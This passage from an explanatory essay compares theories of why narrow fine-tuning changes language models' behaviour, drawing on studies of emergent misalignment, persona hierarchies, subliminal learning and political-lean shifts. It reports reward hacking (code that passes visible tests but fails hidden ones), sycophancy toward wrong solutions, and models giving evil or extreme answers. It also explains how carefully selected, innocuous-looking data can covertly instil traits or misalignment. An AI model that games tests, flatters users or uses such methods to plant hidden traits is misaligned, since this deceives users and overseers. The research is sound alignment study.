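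When Sturgeon and colleagues used the same method on their 15 historical personas, average adoption reached only 50.4% after 32 facts. More famous characters reached 80–100%, while some obscure ones stayed at 0%. A Bayesian could reply that a model can't infer a person it has learned little about.

### Where the analogy with inference fails

Fine-tuning is gradient descent, a long series of small changes to the parameters. It never lists possible speakers or multiplies their probabilities. One contributor to the online discussion *What is a good mathematical framing for 'personas'?* says that gradient descent is strongly suspected, but not proven, to approximate Bayesian learning. Marks and colleagues themselves call the literal claim that fine-tuning amounts to updating a predictive model on evidence "somewhat too strong".

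Exact inference would make the model far more certain than fine-tuning does. With the invented numbers above, the full list of 208 names would reduce the probability of an ordinary modern speaker to about 1 in 10²⁵⁹. Real models still give some ordinary answers. The size and number of training steps partly determine how far a model shifts, but they aren't evidence about who is speaking. For example, a second pass over the same 208 names changes the parameters again without adding evidence.

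The order of training examples also matters in gradient descent, because later examples can partly overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. Under Bayes' rule, ten old bird names followed by five modern answers give the same result as the reverse order. Gradient descent can also produce a behavior that wasn't among the model's initial hypotheses, whereas under Bayes' rule a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

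Another commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay by Marks and colleagues proposed a refinement that partly addresses this. The commenter suggested that training favours kinds of speaker that are both common and close, meaning that the parameters need to change little to produce them. The commenter also sketched a non-moral test. Researchers would first train a model on invented documents about two assistants, John and Sam. John likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, while Sam likes basketball, Dutch painting and the beach. Researchers would then train the model only to express a liking for the beach, and measure how many more documents about John than about Sam it takes before the model reliably expresses a liking for football.

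A quick reversal like the one in the worked example, where five modern answers remove the 19th-century speaker, isn't enough to show that a model has changed its estimate of who is speaking. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a small number of aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but this was mostly due to a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

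### A date, a person or a kind of document

"Who is speaking, when and where" covers several things that a model could infer separately. From the bird names, it might infer that the conversation takes place in America in the 1800s, and adjust its answers as a modern assistant would if transported there. It might instead infer that the speaker is a certain kind of person, perhaps an educated naturalist with a naturalist's opinions and manners. Or it might infer only that the text comes from an old reference book, which needn't have a speaker with a life and a personality.

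Tests usually run these together. The judge that Ye and colleagues used had to decide whether a model behaves like a person living in the 19th century, and one of its criteria was whether the answer treats a year in the 1800s as the speaker's own present. A high score could come from any mixture of setting and identity. Some simple questions for the bird-name model would pull the possibilities apart:

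| Test | If it inferred a date and place | If it inferred a kind of person | If it inferred a kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say in the prompt that the year is 2026 | Old facts and opinions disappear | Old opinions and manners remain | Old-fashioned style remains |
| Ask about its name, work and childhood | No consistent life story | A consistent life story | Text that reads like a reference book |
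| Have it continue a news report with no Assistant in it | The news is from the 19th century | Little change | Little change |

The last test assumes that an inferred person appears only in the Assistant's lines, and the coin-toss result casts doubt on that assumption. Even so, it would be hard to say that a model was playing a character if it set a news report in 1880 but had no stable name or occupation.

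Each kind of inference seems to occur in at least one experiment. In another result from Betley and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite, a model trained to answer like the good Terminator of the second film behaves like the evil one of the first when told that the year is 1984, when the first film takes place. The name stays the same and only the date changes. The Hitler experiment is the clearest case for identity, since its 90 facts fit one man rather than his whole generation. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team got a similar effect with US presidents, including early ones who appear much less often in the pretraining data.

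Models also infer what kind of document they are continuing. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programming notebook's file, including details of the Python version, instead of writing a poem. Such a file doesn't really have a character, so the commenter who proposed the test with John and Sam prefers the term "text-generating processes", of which personas are only one kind.

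Sturgeon and colleagues ran controls that come close to separating these possibilities. They took statements that are false today and measured how much better the ones a historical figure would have believed did on the truth probe than the ones the figure would have rejected, after various texts in the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, 32 first-person facts about the right figure produced a gap of 0.88. Facts drawn at random from the other 14 personas produced 0.67, and neutral text in the style of Wikipedia produced 0.33. The personas range from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, so the random facts described no single person or date. Most of the effect in this model therefore came from something vaguer, such as the presence of first-person accounts from the past. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, by contrast, only the right figure's facts produced a positive gap, of 1.18, while the random facts produced −0.27.

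In the bird experiment, the answer of 38 states suggests a loose period rather than Audubon or his book. The scattered archaic fragments from the small Gemma model could come from an old kind of text as easily as from a person. The model may therefore infer where the text comes from, as the inferred-speaker view holds, without always inferring a person.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Training may change a persona, but a model has more than one. A developer can give the same assistant a playful manner in one product and a strict one in another by changing the system prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that these local personas all depend on a default persona, the assistant that appears when there is no special instruction. If so, training that changes the default should affect behaviour everywhere, while training that changes only a local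 persona should affect behaviour only where that persona is used.

A value-neutral accident at OpenAI partly prompted the work by Zhao and colleagues. The company had rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona prompt, and the habit spread to other personas, so that a chatbot mentioned goblins in conversations where they were irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues studied four trained behaviours: mentioning goblins, shorter reasoning, sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong solution) and reward hacking, which means cheating on a task's scoring, for example with code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. They trained each behaviour under 15 system prompts in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which produced 120 fine-tuned models.

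They measured how far a behaviour spreads by its narrowness, which is its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts, excluding prompts that ask for the behaviour. If a model mentions goblins equally often under every prompt, the narrowness is 0. To measure persona distance, they ran 10,000 passages of web text through the model before fine-tuning, under each system prompt, and averaged the activations at the last input token. For each prompt, they then took the cosine distance (a measure of the angle between two lists of numbers) between this average and the average with no system message, and averaged that distance over several layers.

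Training prompts further from the default gave narrower behaviour. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation varied between behaviours, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank training prompts, not to estimate how far a behaviour will spread.

To test whether closeness to the default causes the spread, they moved a prompt that told the model to be a "Playful Mentor" closer and trained again. They first trained the model to respond to 8,000 passages of web text under this prompt exactly as it would have with no system message, which cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then taught it one of the behaviours under the same prompt. The narrowness of reward hacking fell from 18.5 points without the first stage to −0.1 with it, so the cheating became as common under other prompts as under the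 one used in training. For sycophancy it fell from 26.0 to 5.6, but for goblins only from 61.9 to 51.3.

The controls weaken this evidence slightly. Training the Playful Mentor to imitate other personas also made reward hacking spread more broadly, with narrowness falling to between 7.4 and 11.6 points. Another control used two unrelated prompts in the first stage, which left the distance almost unchanged. Narrowness then rose to 26.0 points for reward hacking but still fell to 16.9 for sycophancy. Some of the broadening therefore probably comes from the extra training itself. However, imitating the default had the largest effect on all three behaviours, as the theory predicts.

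Preserving the model's default behavior during fine-tuning also makes the trained behavior less common under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for any change in how the model responds with no system message. They trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, it also mentioned them in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. With the penalty, this fell to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%.

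This may explain why the shift from training on bird names reaches ordinary conversations. If the training examples have no system prompt, or only a bland one, they change the default persona directly. But Zhao and colleagues measured whether a behaviour spreads from one system prompt to another, not whether it brings new behaviours on other subjects. A model could mention goblins under every prompt without taking on a medieval storyteller's other traits. The paper's persona distance is also just a distance between average activations, so someone who doubts that the model infers a speaker could read it as a measure of how similar two contexts are.

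## The view that similarity and correlation in the data suffice

On the data-similarity view, training on one subject affects a model's responses to other prompts to the extent that the model processes them like the training examples. Ordinary statistical models also generalize this way. A model that predicts house prices from sales in one town will apply that town's quirks to similar towns, and nobody needs a persona to explain this. If similarity also explains emergent misalignment and the effects of training on old bird names, there is no need to posit personas there either.

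### Predicting harmful answers from distance

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Mingxuan Li and three colleagues at the University of Chicago tried to use the model before fine-tuning to predict which prompts would draw harmful answers afterward. They started with 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Many of these prompts, like a request to translate a sentence, leave little room for malice. So they had a small Qwen model answer every prompt under an instruction to be evil, and kept the 822 prompts whose answers an LLM judge scored above 50 out of 100 for evilness.

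They then measured how far each prompt lay from the training data inside the untouched model. If *h*(*x*) is the model's activations at the last token of prompt *x*, and *μ* is the average of those activations over all the training prompts, the distance is

1 − cos(*h*(*x*), *μ*)

This is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Finally, they fine-tuned six open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. In all 12, prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.73. It was −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the nearby prompts don't simply draw bad answers from any model.

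The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts into bins of up to 20 and correlated the bins' averages, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the best layer for each setting, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Their judge's scores correlated with a human's at only 0.60. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, so part of the apparent effect of distance may arise because open-ended questions give a model more opportunity to answer harmfully. Insecure code shows no strong link between open-endedness and distance, yet models trained on it still tend to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data.

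Zhang and colleagues found a compatible result in a separate study. The more the activations for training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them.

However, distance poorly predicts the effect of small edits. Li and colleagues took the eight standard misalignment questions and either paraphrased them or added a few random tokens at the end. The random tokens alone could move a question's evilness score by more than 50 points, and distance predicted almost none of this variation, with correlations between −0.23 and +0.07. A direction they fitted by regression did better, with correlations between +0.33 and +0.75. But they fitted it to the fine-tuned model's own evilness scores on the 822 prompts, so it describes a shift that has already happened.

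### Format, directions and persona prompts

Li and colleagues rewrote datasets and found that changing only the format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. If a model infers a character from its training data, one might expect the same content to suggest the same character in any format. They turned a question about blood donation into a request for a function that takes the donor's details and returns a verdict. In a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos became the value returned by a function about musical taste. They also turned the insecure code into advice. They conclude that the advice format produces more misalignment than the code format and is closer to the test questions.

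A defender of the inferred-speaker view can reply that format is also evidence about the speaker. Someone who tells you they love out-of-tune recorders is stating a preference, while a programmer who types the same words into a function may just be filling in a template. Vetter and colleagues' villain documents had little effect until a model turned their themes into questions and answers, a result consistent with either view.

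The format also affects what happens inside the model. A misalignment direction is the average difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Soligo and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets end up with nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues got that result only when the datasets shared a conversational format:

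| Model | Training datasets compared | Average similarity of the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | +0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
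| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

The first two rows are the most informative. They show that bad medical advice is more similar to bad taste in the same format than to bad medical advice in a different format.

Removing a direction found in one fine-tuned model can increase misalignment in another. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This counts against the bad-traits view, since a single direction for badness ought to work in both models. However, OpenAI found that its toxic persona feature was raised in every misaligned version of GPT-4o that it compared.

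Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on insecure code with prompting four models to be evil, either by instructing them or by showing them eight evil answers. For this test they used all 2,000 prompts, because they had chosen the 822 with the help of an evil instruction. The correlation between distance and evilness was again strong in the trained models, averaging −0.75, but it averaged −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the eight examples. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a wholesale switch to an evil persona.

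The −0.08 averages over opposite results, including −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma. An instruction to be evil also applies equally to every question that follows it, whereas a model is trained in a particular context. If the prompt helps determine which character appears, as Marks and colleagues hold, a prompt that resembles the training data should make the trained character more likely. The distance pattern therefore fits their account as well. The comparison does count against the cruder idea that the model becomes an evil character on all subjects alike.

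### Subliminal learning

All of that evidence concerns harm. The most striking non-moral support for the data-similarity view is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loves cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the lists without the instruction about cats. The student became more likely to say a cat when asked for its favourite animal.

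No human reader could tell from the numbers 412, 533, 654 that the writer likes cats. One hypothesis is that some tokens are entangled, so making a certain number more probable unavoidably makes an unrelated word more probable too. Evidence also suggests that the trait is transmitted at the few positions where the teacher and the student would have predicted different numbers, since leaving those positions out of training eliminates the effect.

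The effect depends heavily on context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, always with Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name. In their best setting, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when they switched off what the student had learned everywhere except at the word "Qwen". This looks more like a conditioned association than a change of character.

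The "LoRA" in their title is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute and trains a small add-on to the model's parameters. They found subliminal learning only with add-ons of intermediate size, and not in full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters. But that seems to depend on the training settings, because subliminal learning also occurs with other sizes and in full fine-tuning when the learning rate is suitable and there is enough data.

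*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the activations. Removing that direction from the teacher while it generated numbers almost eliminated the transfer of the trait. Adding it to a model with no instruction produced numbers that did pass on the trait. However, in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), training only a single added direction on the numbers worked when the teacher had been steered with a direction but failed when it had been instructed in words, so one direction may be too simple a description of what an instruction does.

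### Logit-linear selection

Subliminal learning needs a teacher that already has the trait. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that ordinary data can do the same job if one picks the right examples. Their method, logit-linear selection, gives every example a score. For a prompt *x*, a reply *y* and a system prompt *s* that states a trait, such as a love of owls, the score is

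log *p*(*y* | *s*, *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*)

The score is positive if stating the trait makes the reply more likely. The researchers keep the highest-scoring examples and fine-tune on them without *s*.

The method works best on preference data, where each prompt comes with a preferred reply and a rejected one and training widens the gap between them. The score for a pair is the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's. Here is an example with invented probabilities, in which *s* states a love of owls and the user asks how to start saving money:

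| Reply | Probability without *s* | Probability with *s* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Set a little aside each week." (preferred) | 0.010 | 0.012 | log 1.2 = +0.18 |
| "Open an account and automate it." (rejected) | 0.020 | 0.018 | log 0.9 = −0.11 |

The pair scores 0.18 + 0.11 = 0.29. Neither reply has anything to do with owls, and training on this one pair would have no noticeable effect, but small scores can add up over many pairs. If 10,000 pairs each score +0.29 or −0.29 at random, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 29 in either direction. If a researcher instead selects 10,000 pairs that all score +0.29, the total is 2,900.

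The theory behind this relies on a regularity that some of the same researchers had found in many language models. The log probability of a reply is roughly a dot product of two long lists of numbers:

log *p*(*y* | *s*, *x*) ≈ ⟨*φ*(*s*), *ψ*(*x*, *y*)⟩

The first list, *φ*(*s*), depends only on the system prompt *s*, and the second, *ψ*(*x*, *y*), depends only on the prompt *x* and reply *y*. Lists of about 10,000 numbers capture most of the structure. If ∅ stands for an empty system prompt, the score is roughly ⟨*φ*(*s*) − *φ*(∅), *ψ*(*x*, *y*)⟩, which measures how far the example points towards the trait. The theory assumes that fine-tuning leaves *ψ* mostly unchanged and moves *φ*(∅), the model's default position. Training on many examples that point slightly towards owls should therefore move the default towards *φ*(*s*).

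In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026) describes how the team scored a standard collection of preference data for training helpful assistants, kept the top tenth for each trait, and removed every example that mentioned the target animal. When asked about personal budgeting, one resulting model warned that an elephant in the bushes could trample the whole plan. The team also used only English examples to get models to answer in other languages. They used a system prompt about an evil ruler to select data that made models give misaligned answers.

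The selected data also worked on models from other families, whereas number sequences did not. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports the same for sycophancy and misalignment, with a stronger effect than randomly chosen preference data produced.

Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to be less effective for ordinary examples with a single reply, because such datasets are less varied. Ye and colleagues used a single-reply version to search for datasets with side effects. They divided each score by the length of the reply and kept the best 150 of 50,000 examples for each behaviour.

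The data-similarity view can explain non-moral shifts because its mechanism is general. The mechanism applies equally to a fondness for elephants, the use of a particular language and a desire for power.

### The trace that narrow training leaves

There is also direct evidence that narrow fine-tuning affects how a model processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models. Some had been trained on false facts about baking, some on harmful advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

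Between 20% and 80% of the top words translated from these averages were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model. The words for the cat-loving model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", though its training data had contained only numbers. When the difference was added back at greater strength, the risky-finance model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by talking about tripling one's risk. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with 50 attempts.

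Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by treating baking as more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along the trace with the original model's values. Three models then got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the trace, even at one unrelated sample for every ten on the subject. Ordinary post-training on broad data left little or no trace.

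Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that a constant change to a model's activations can be enough for surprising generalisation. They trained Gemma 3 12B to choose either the risky or the safe option in many made-up scenarios. The model could then describe itself as risky or cautious, although no example had used such labels. When they trained only one layer, the training shifted the activations along almost the same line everywhere, even on a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Training a single vector from scratch and adding it to the activations worked about as well. In the model trained to be safe, the words closest to the learned direction included "lowering" and "cautious".

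### Could a constant bias produce 19th-century answers?

Neither study included a model trained on the old bird names, but the idea is easy to apply to one. Suppose that training on the names adds the same vector to the activations for every prompt, and that this vector raises 19th-century answers relative to modern ones by a fixed amount. The model would then favour 19th-century answers on every subject without estimating who is speaking.

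A fixed bias toward 19th-century answers would change the probability of some answers much more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it adds 4 to the log odds of a 19th-century answer, which multiplies the odds by about 55. If the model was originally 50 times more likely to name a modern invention than an old one, it now names an old one slightly more than half the time. If it was 10,000 times more likely to say that the US has 50 states than 38, it still says 38 only about 0.5% of the time. A speaker who lives in 1880 would give both old answers reliably. A simple bias should therefore produce rates of 19th-century answers that vary greatly with the model's original confidence, and answers that often clash within one conversation, whereas switching between speakers should produce more similar rates and answers that agree.

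The traces that Minder and colleagues found reflect what a dataset's examples have in common. The bird-name replies are all short and all give old names for birds. Of these features, only the age of the names can change how many states the model reports, so the vector has to represent a period rather than birds.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) suggests when a model might generalise along a property like that. Mehri and Schütze trained models on invented facts that followed real ones, without stating the link. For example, every European place in a fictional novel might have a crab as its emblem. A model that had learned that Paris's emblem was the crab could often guess that Munich's was too. Models did this better when a linear classifier could more easily read the underlying property, here the continent, from their activations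 before training. Within each of 11 models, the correlation between this readability and the model's success was between 0.87 and 0.92 across 70 such relations. Readability also predicted success better than how well the model could recall the original facts. By analogy, a model might generalise by period only if its activations for "Arctic Yager" clearly mark the name as old. That could be one reason why GPT-4.1 shows the effect and some smaller models barely do. But generalising from Paris to Munich is a much smaller step than generalising from bird names to telegraphs, so the result may not carry over.

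Clarke and colleagues offer a statistical account of the bird-name effect. They attached 600 old names to requests from a user called Michael. With these names alone, at most 10.0% of answers to Michael's other questions showed the 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 modern bird names in reply to users called James and Alice raised the rate for Michael to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in Gemma-3-4b-it, while the rate for other users stayed low.

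They explain this with ridge regression, a method that fits data while keeping its coefficients small. The regression has to attribute the old names to one of two features, the bird question or the name Michael. When the two always occur together, it blames the bird question, which is the larger feature, and so nothing spreads to questions about other things. The modern names show that bird questions alone don't call for old answers, so the blame moves to Michael, who can ask about anything. The predicted share of the trait that appears is

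*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*𝒸))

where *n*ₚ is the number of old names, *n*𝒸 is the number of added examples, *q* is how closely those examples resemble the bird questions, and *a* and *c* are constants that reflect the penalty. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 600 old names alone give 3%, and adding the 20,000 modern ones with *q* = 1 gives 28%. With unrelated examples, *q* is 0 and the figure stays at 3%. In a related test, ordinary instruction data likewise produced almost no persona.

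The formula correctly predicts the direction of these effects without assuming a speaker. But it treats the 19th-century persona as a single given quantity and doesn't explain why training on old bird names should lead a model to mention telegraphs. It also predicts that training on old names with no distinguishing cue will have almost no effect on answers to other questions, but Betley and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained GPT-4.1.

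### What similarity leaves out

The distance results have the same gap, because distance indicates where a shift will appear but not what it will consist of. The measure behind the −0.73 uses only the prompts in the training data, not the replies. If someone replaced all the bad medical advice with good advice on the same questions, every distance would stay the same, but the harmful answers should mostly disappear. Li and colleagues knew to look for evil answers because they knew what kind of replies they had trained on.

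A supporter could include the replies in the similarity measure and say that old bird names are similar to a count of 38 states in the model's activations. But the two are alike only in belonging to the same period. If "similarity" covers whatever the model has learned about which facts and words go with which period, the data-similarity view includes much of the inferred-speaker view and is just as easy to fit to results after the fact.

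Logit-linear selection does better because its score depends on the replies and on a particular trait. But the score compares a reply's probability with and without a system prompt describing a speaker, such as an owl lover or an evil ruler. In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) write that the fine-tuned model behaves as if it had been given that system prompt.

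The selection score also measures how strongly a reply points to a particular speaker. By Bayes' rule, if *p*(*y* | *x*) is the model's average over all the speakers it considers possible, then *p*(*y* | *s*, *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*) is the factor by which the reply multiplies the probability of speaker *s*, and the score is the logarithm of that factor. In the example above, the advice to set a little aside each week makes an owl-lover 1.2 times as probable. Adding up the scores across a dataset therefore adds up evidence about who wrote it, which is what the inferred-speaker view says training does.

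That doesn't settle the question in favour of speakers, because *s* can be any instruction. Selection also works for an instruction to reply in Spanish, which describes a rule more than a person. Subliminal learning is even harder to interpret as inference about a writer. Number sequences generally transmit a preference for cats only when the teacher and student start as copies of the same model, whereas any capable reader should be able to recognise real evidence about a writer. The transfer therefore seems to depend on quirks of one model's parameters. Those quirks can't explain the results with the bird names, which came from a printed book rather than from another model.

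## How broad and how reliable the non-moral shifts are

The three views are different explanations of why fine-tuning on old bird names changes a model's answers about inventions, and the frequency of such value-neutral shifts matters for all three. A defender of the bad-traits view can set these shifts aside if they are rare accidents, but if they turn up wherever researchers look, a theory that covers only vices leaves out much of its subject. The largest set of results so far concerns political leaning, and a moderate lean to the left or right isn't a vice in the way that malice is.

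### Two hundred dry answers about economics

For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small datasets that pass content moderation and contain no slurs or conspiracy theories. Their main dataset has 200 questions about economics, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. On what to tax, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses that taxes on capital discourage investment, the left-leaning one stresses that the richest people hold much of the wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. All three are written in measured academic prose. The researchers used keyword filters and manual review to keep other subjects out.

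Other datasets cover musical taste and work. In one, a fan of country music or a fan of pop, indie and hip-hop answers 100 questions about songs and artists. In another, a classical-music snob or someone who enjoys everything answers 150 questions about musical aesthetics. Others have 62 practical questions about business and finance, and 50 about workplace policy, which a consultant answers by pointing to unfair systems rather than individual failings. The insecure-code dataset, by comparison, had 6,000 examples.

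An LLM judge scored each answer's political lean from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question *p* and a topic *k*, the shift is

Δₖ(*p*) = *s̄*ₖ(*p*, fine-tuned model) − *s̄*ₖ(*p*, original model)

where *s̄* is the average score over repeated answers. Averaging Δ over a topic's questions gives the shift for that topic, and a negative number means a move to the right. The breadth of a shift is the range of topics, absent from the training data, on which this average differs significantly from zero. Amplification is the fine-tuned model's shift minus the shift that few-shot prompting produces, when the original model sees a few of the same training examples in its prompt.

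The right-leaning economics data moved GPT-4.1 to the right on all ten main test topics, from 0.13 on cultural taste to 0.32 on criminal justice. The left-leaning data moved it to the left on all ten, by 0.15 to 0.23. On new economics questions, the two models each moved by about 0.25, so most of the shift carried over to subjects such as medicine and history before 1900. The table gives averages across topics.

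| Training data and model | Right-leaning version | Left-leaning version | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic economics, GPT-4.1 | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| The same content in an assistant's tone, GPT-4.1 | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Practical business and finance, GPT-4.1 | −0.13 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| Academic economics mixed with generic data, GPT-4.1 | −0.02 | +0.10 | Not tested |
| Academic economics, Gemma-3 12B | −0.04 | +0.09 | −0.06 |

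Fine-tuning on only 50 examples of the workplace answers had about 90% of the effect of fine-tuning on the left-leaning economics data. Fine-tuning on country music data moved the model as far to the right as fine-tuning on economics data did.

These nearly symmetrical shifts are hard to explain with the bad-traits view. A link between vices might explain a shift in one direction, if that direction could be called bad, but training on the same questions moved the model in either direction, depending on the answers.

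Some of the changes were plainly bad, though. Graham and colleagues asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about...?", mostly about ethnic and other social groups, and counted the answers that a judge labelled extreme. The original model gave none. The rate was 28% after fine-tuning on the right-leaning economics data and 51% after the country-music data, but only 1% and 6% after their left-leaning counterparts. These figures are rough because there were only eight questions, and the 95% interval around the 28% runs from 7% to 48%.

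The right-leaning economics model gave more extreme answers than the original model to prompts that invite extreme political views, both right-wing and left-wing. On 85 right-wing prompts, its extremity score was 0.28, compared with 0.09 for the original model. On 85 left-wing prompts, the scores were 0.31 and 0.11. Conservative economic views don't obviously explain the increase in left-wing extremism. Part of the effect is probably a general loss of restraint, like the drift away from post-training that Hunter and colleagues found in models they had trained on other traits.

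### Holidays, jigsaw puzzles and the word "right"

The economics models also shifted on eight everyday subjects, including holiday plans and food. Among the music models, GPT-4.1 trained on the snob's answers moved to the right by 0.19 on social norms and 0.17 on daily life, with no clear change on food and drink or on technology habits. Training on the answers of the person who enjoys everything moved it to the left on all eight subjects, by 0.08 to 0.18. Training on the pop, indie and hip-hop fan's answers moved it to the left on all ten political topics but produced a clear change on only three of the eight everyday subjects.

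As a negative control, Graham and colleagues used 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The political models' answers to these barely changed, which suggests that the other shifts are ideological and not a general side effect of fine-tuning.

Scores on the same 46 control questions moved a great deal in another experiment, where the training data answered 100 questions about food safety and the judge scored answers from scientific to credulous. The control scores moved by −0.27 after training on accurate, technical answers, by +0.27 when the same accurate content was written in the voice of a wellness magazine, and by +0.59 after training on pseudoscience. So the political models' control scores probably stayed steady because jigsaw puzzles give a model little to be left-wing or right-wing about, and their answers may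 still have changed in other respects.

The facts in the wellness-magazine version were correct and only the tone was unusual, but the model still became more credulous about architecture (+0.55), religion (+0.49) and pet care (+0.37). Its score for pushing back against users who described dangerous delusions or plans also fell from 0.74 to 0.58, although nothing in the data rewarded bad advice. The inferred-speaker view explains these shifts simply, because people who write about refrigerators in terms of purity and contamination tend to be credulous about other subjects too.

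But one result looks like word association. Graham and colleagues asked 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. Right-leaning training made GPT-4.1 choose right, clockwise and starboard more often, and left-leaning training did the opposite. The share of rightward choices was 46.8% in the original model, about 54–55% in the right-leaning models and 39–42% in the left-leaning ones. Choices between east and west didn't change, and Gemma-3's choices hardly changed on a similar test. It's hard to see why a speaker's political views would affect which way they stir a pot. The data-similarity view explains the GPT-4.1 result much better, because a change in the activations that represents "right-wing" could easily make the word "right" more likely too.

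The snob model's results suggest that it was imitating a particular kind of speaker. It moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08) and non-Western politics (+0.10), as one might expect of a haughty professor. In slides about their work, Graham and colleagues write that the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing. They add that they don't really know the mechanism yet.

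### Why "balanced" data shifted the model

Fine-tuning on the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right on all ten topics. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that balanced economics has right-wing implications relative to GPT-4.1, which already leans left.

The model may instead have learned only to set out both sides. Answers that do this score close to 0.5 whatever the subject, so a model that starts on the left will seem to move towards the centre. On new economics questions, the original model scored 0.54 and the model trained on balanced data scored 0.50. Gemma-3 started at 0.58, and the balanced data moved its average further to the right (−0.060) than the right-leaning data did (−0.039). Even the accurate food-safety answers, which have no political slant, moved its average by −0.032.

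Forced-choice questions rule out this kind of even-handed prose. When Gemma-3 had to pick between a left-wing and a right-wing option, it chose the left-wing one 17.9 percentage points less often after fine-tuning on the right-leaning data and 6.5 points less often after fine-tuning on the balanced data. Some of the shift from the balanced data therefore seems to be a change in opinions, but the judge's scores reflect both the model's opinions and how it tends to present them.

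Tone also affects the shifts. Rewriting the economics answers in ChatGPT's friendly style, while keeping their content the same, cut the rightward shift from 0.20 to 0.13 and the leftward one from 0.19 to 0.16. Extreme answers to the eight open questions fell from 28% to 2%. The inferred-speaker explanation would be that the familiar tone is evidence that the usual Assistant is speaking, rather than somebody else. The prompt distance used in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* can't account for the difference, because both versions have identical questions.

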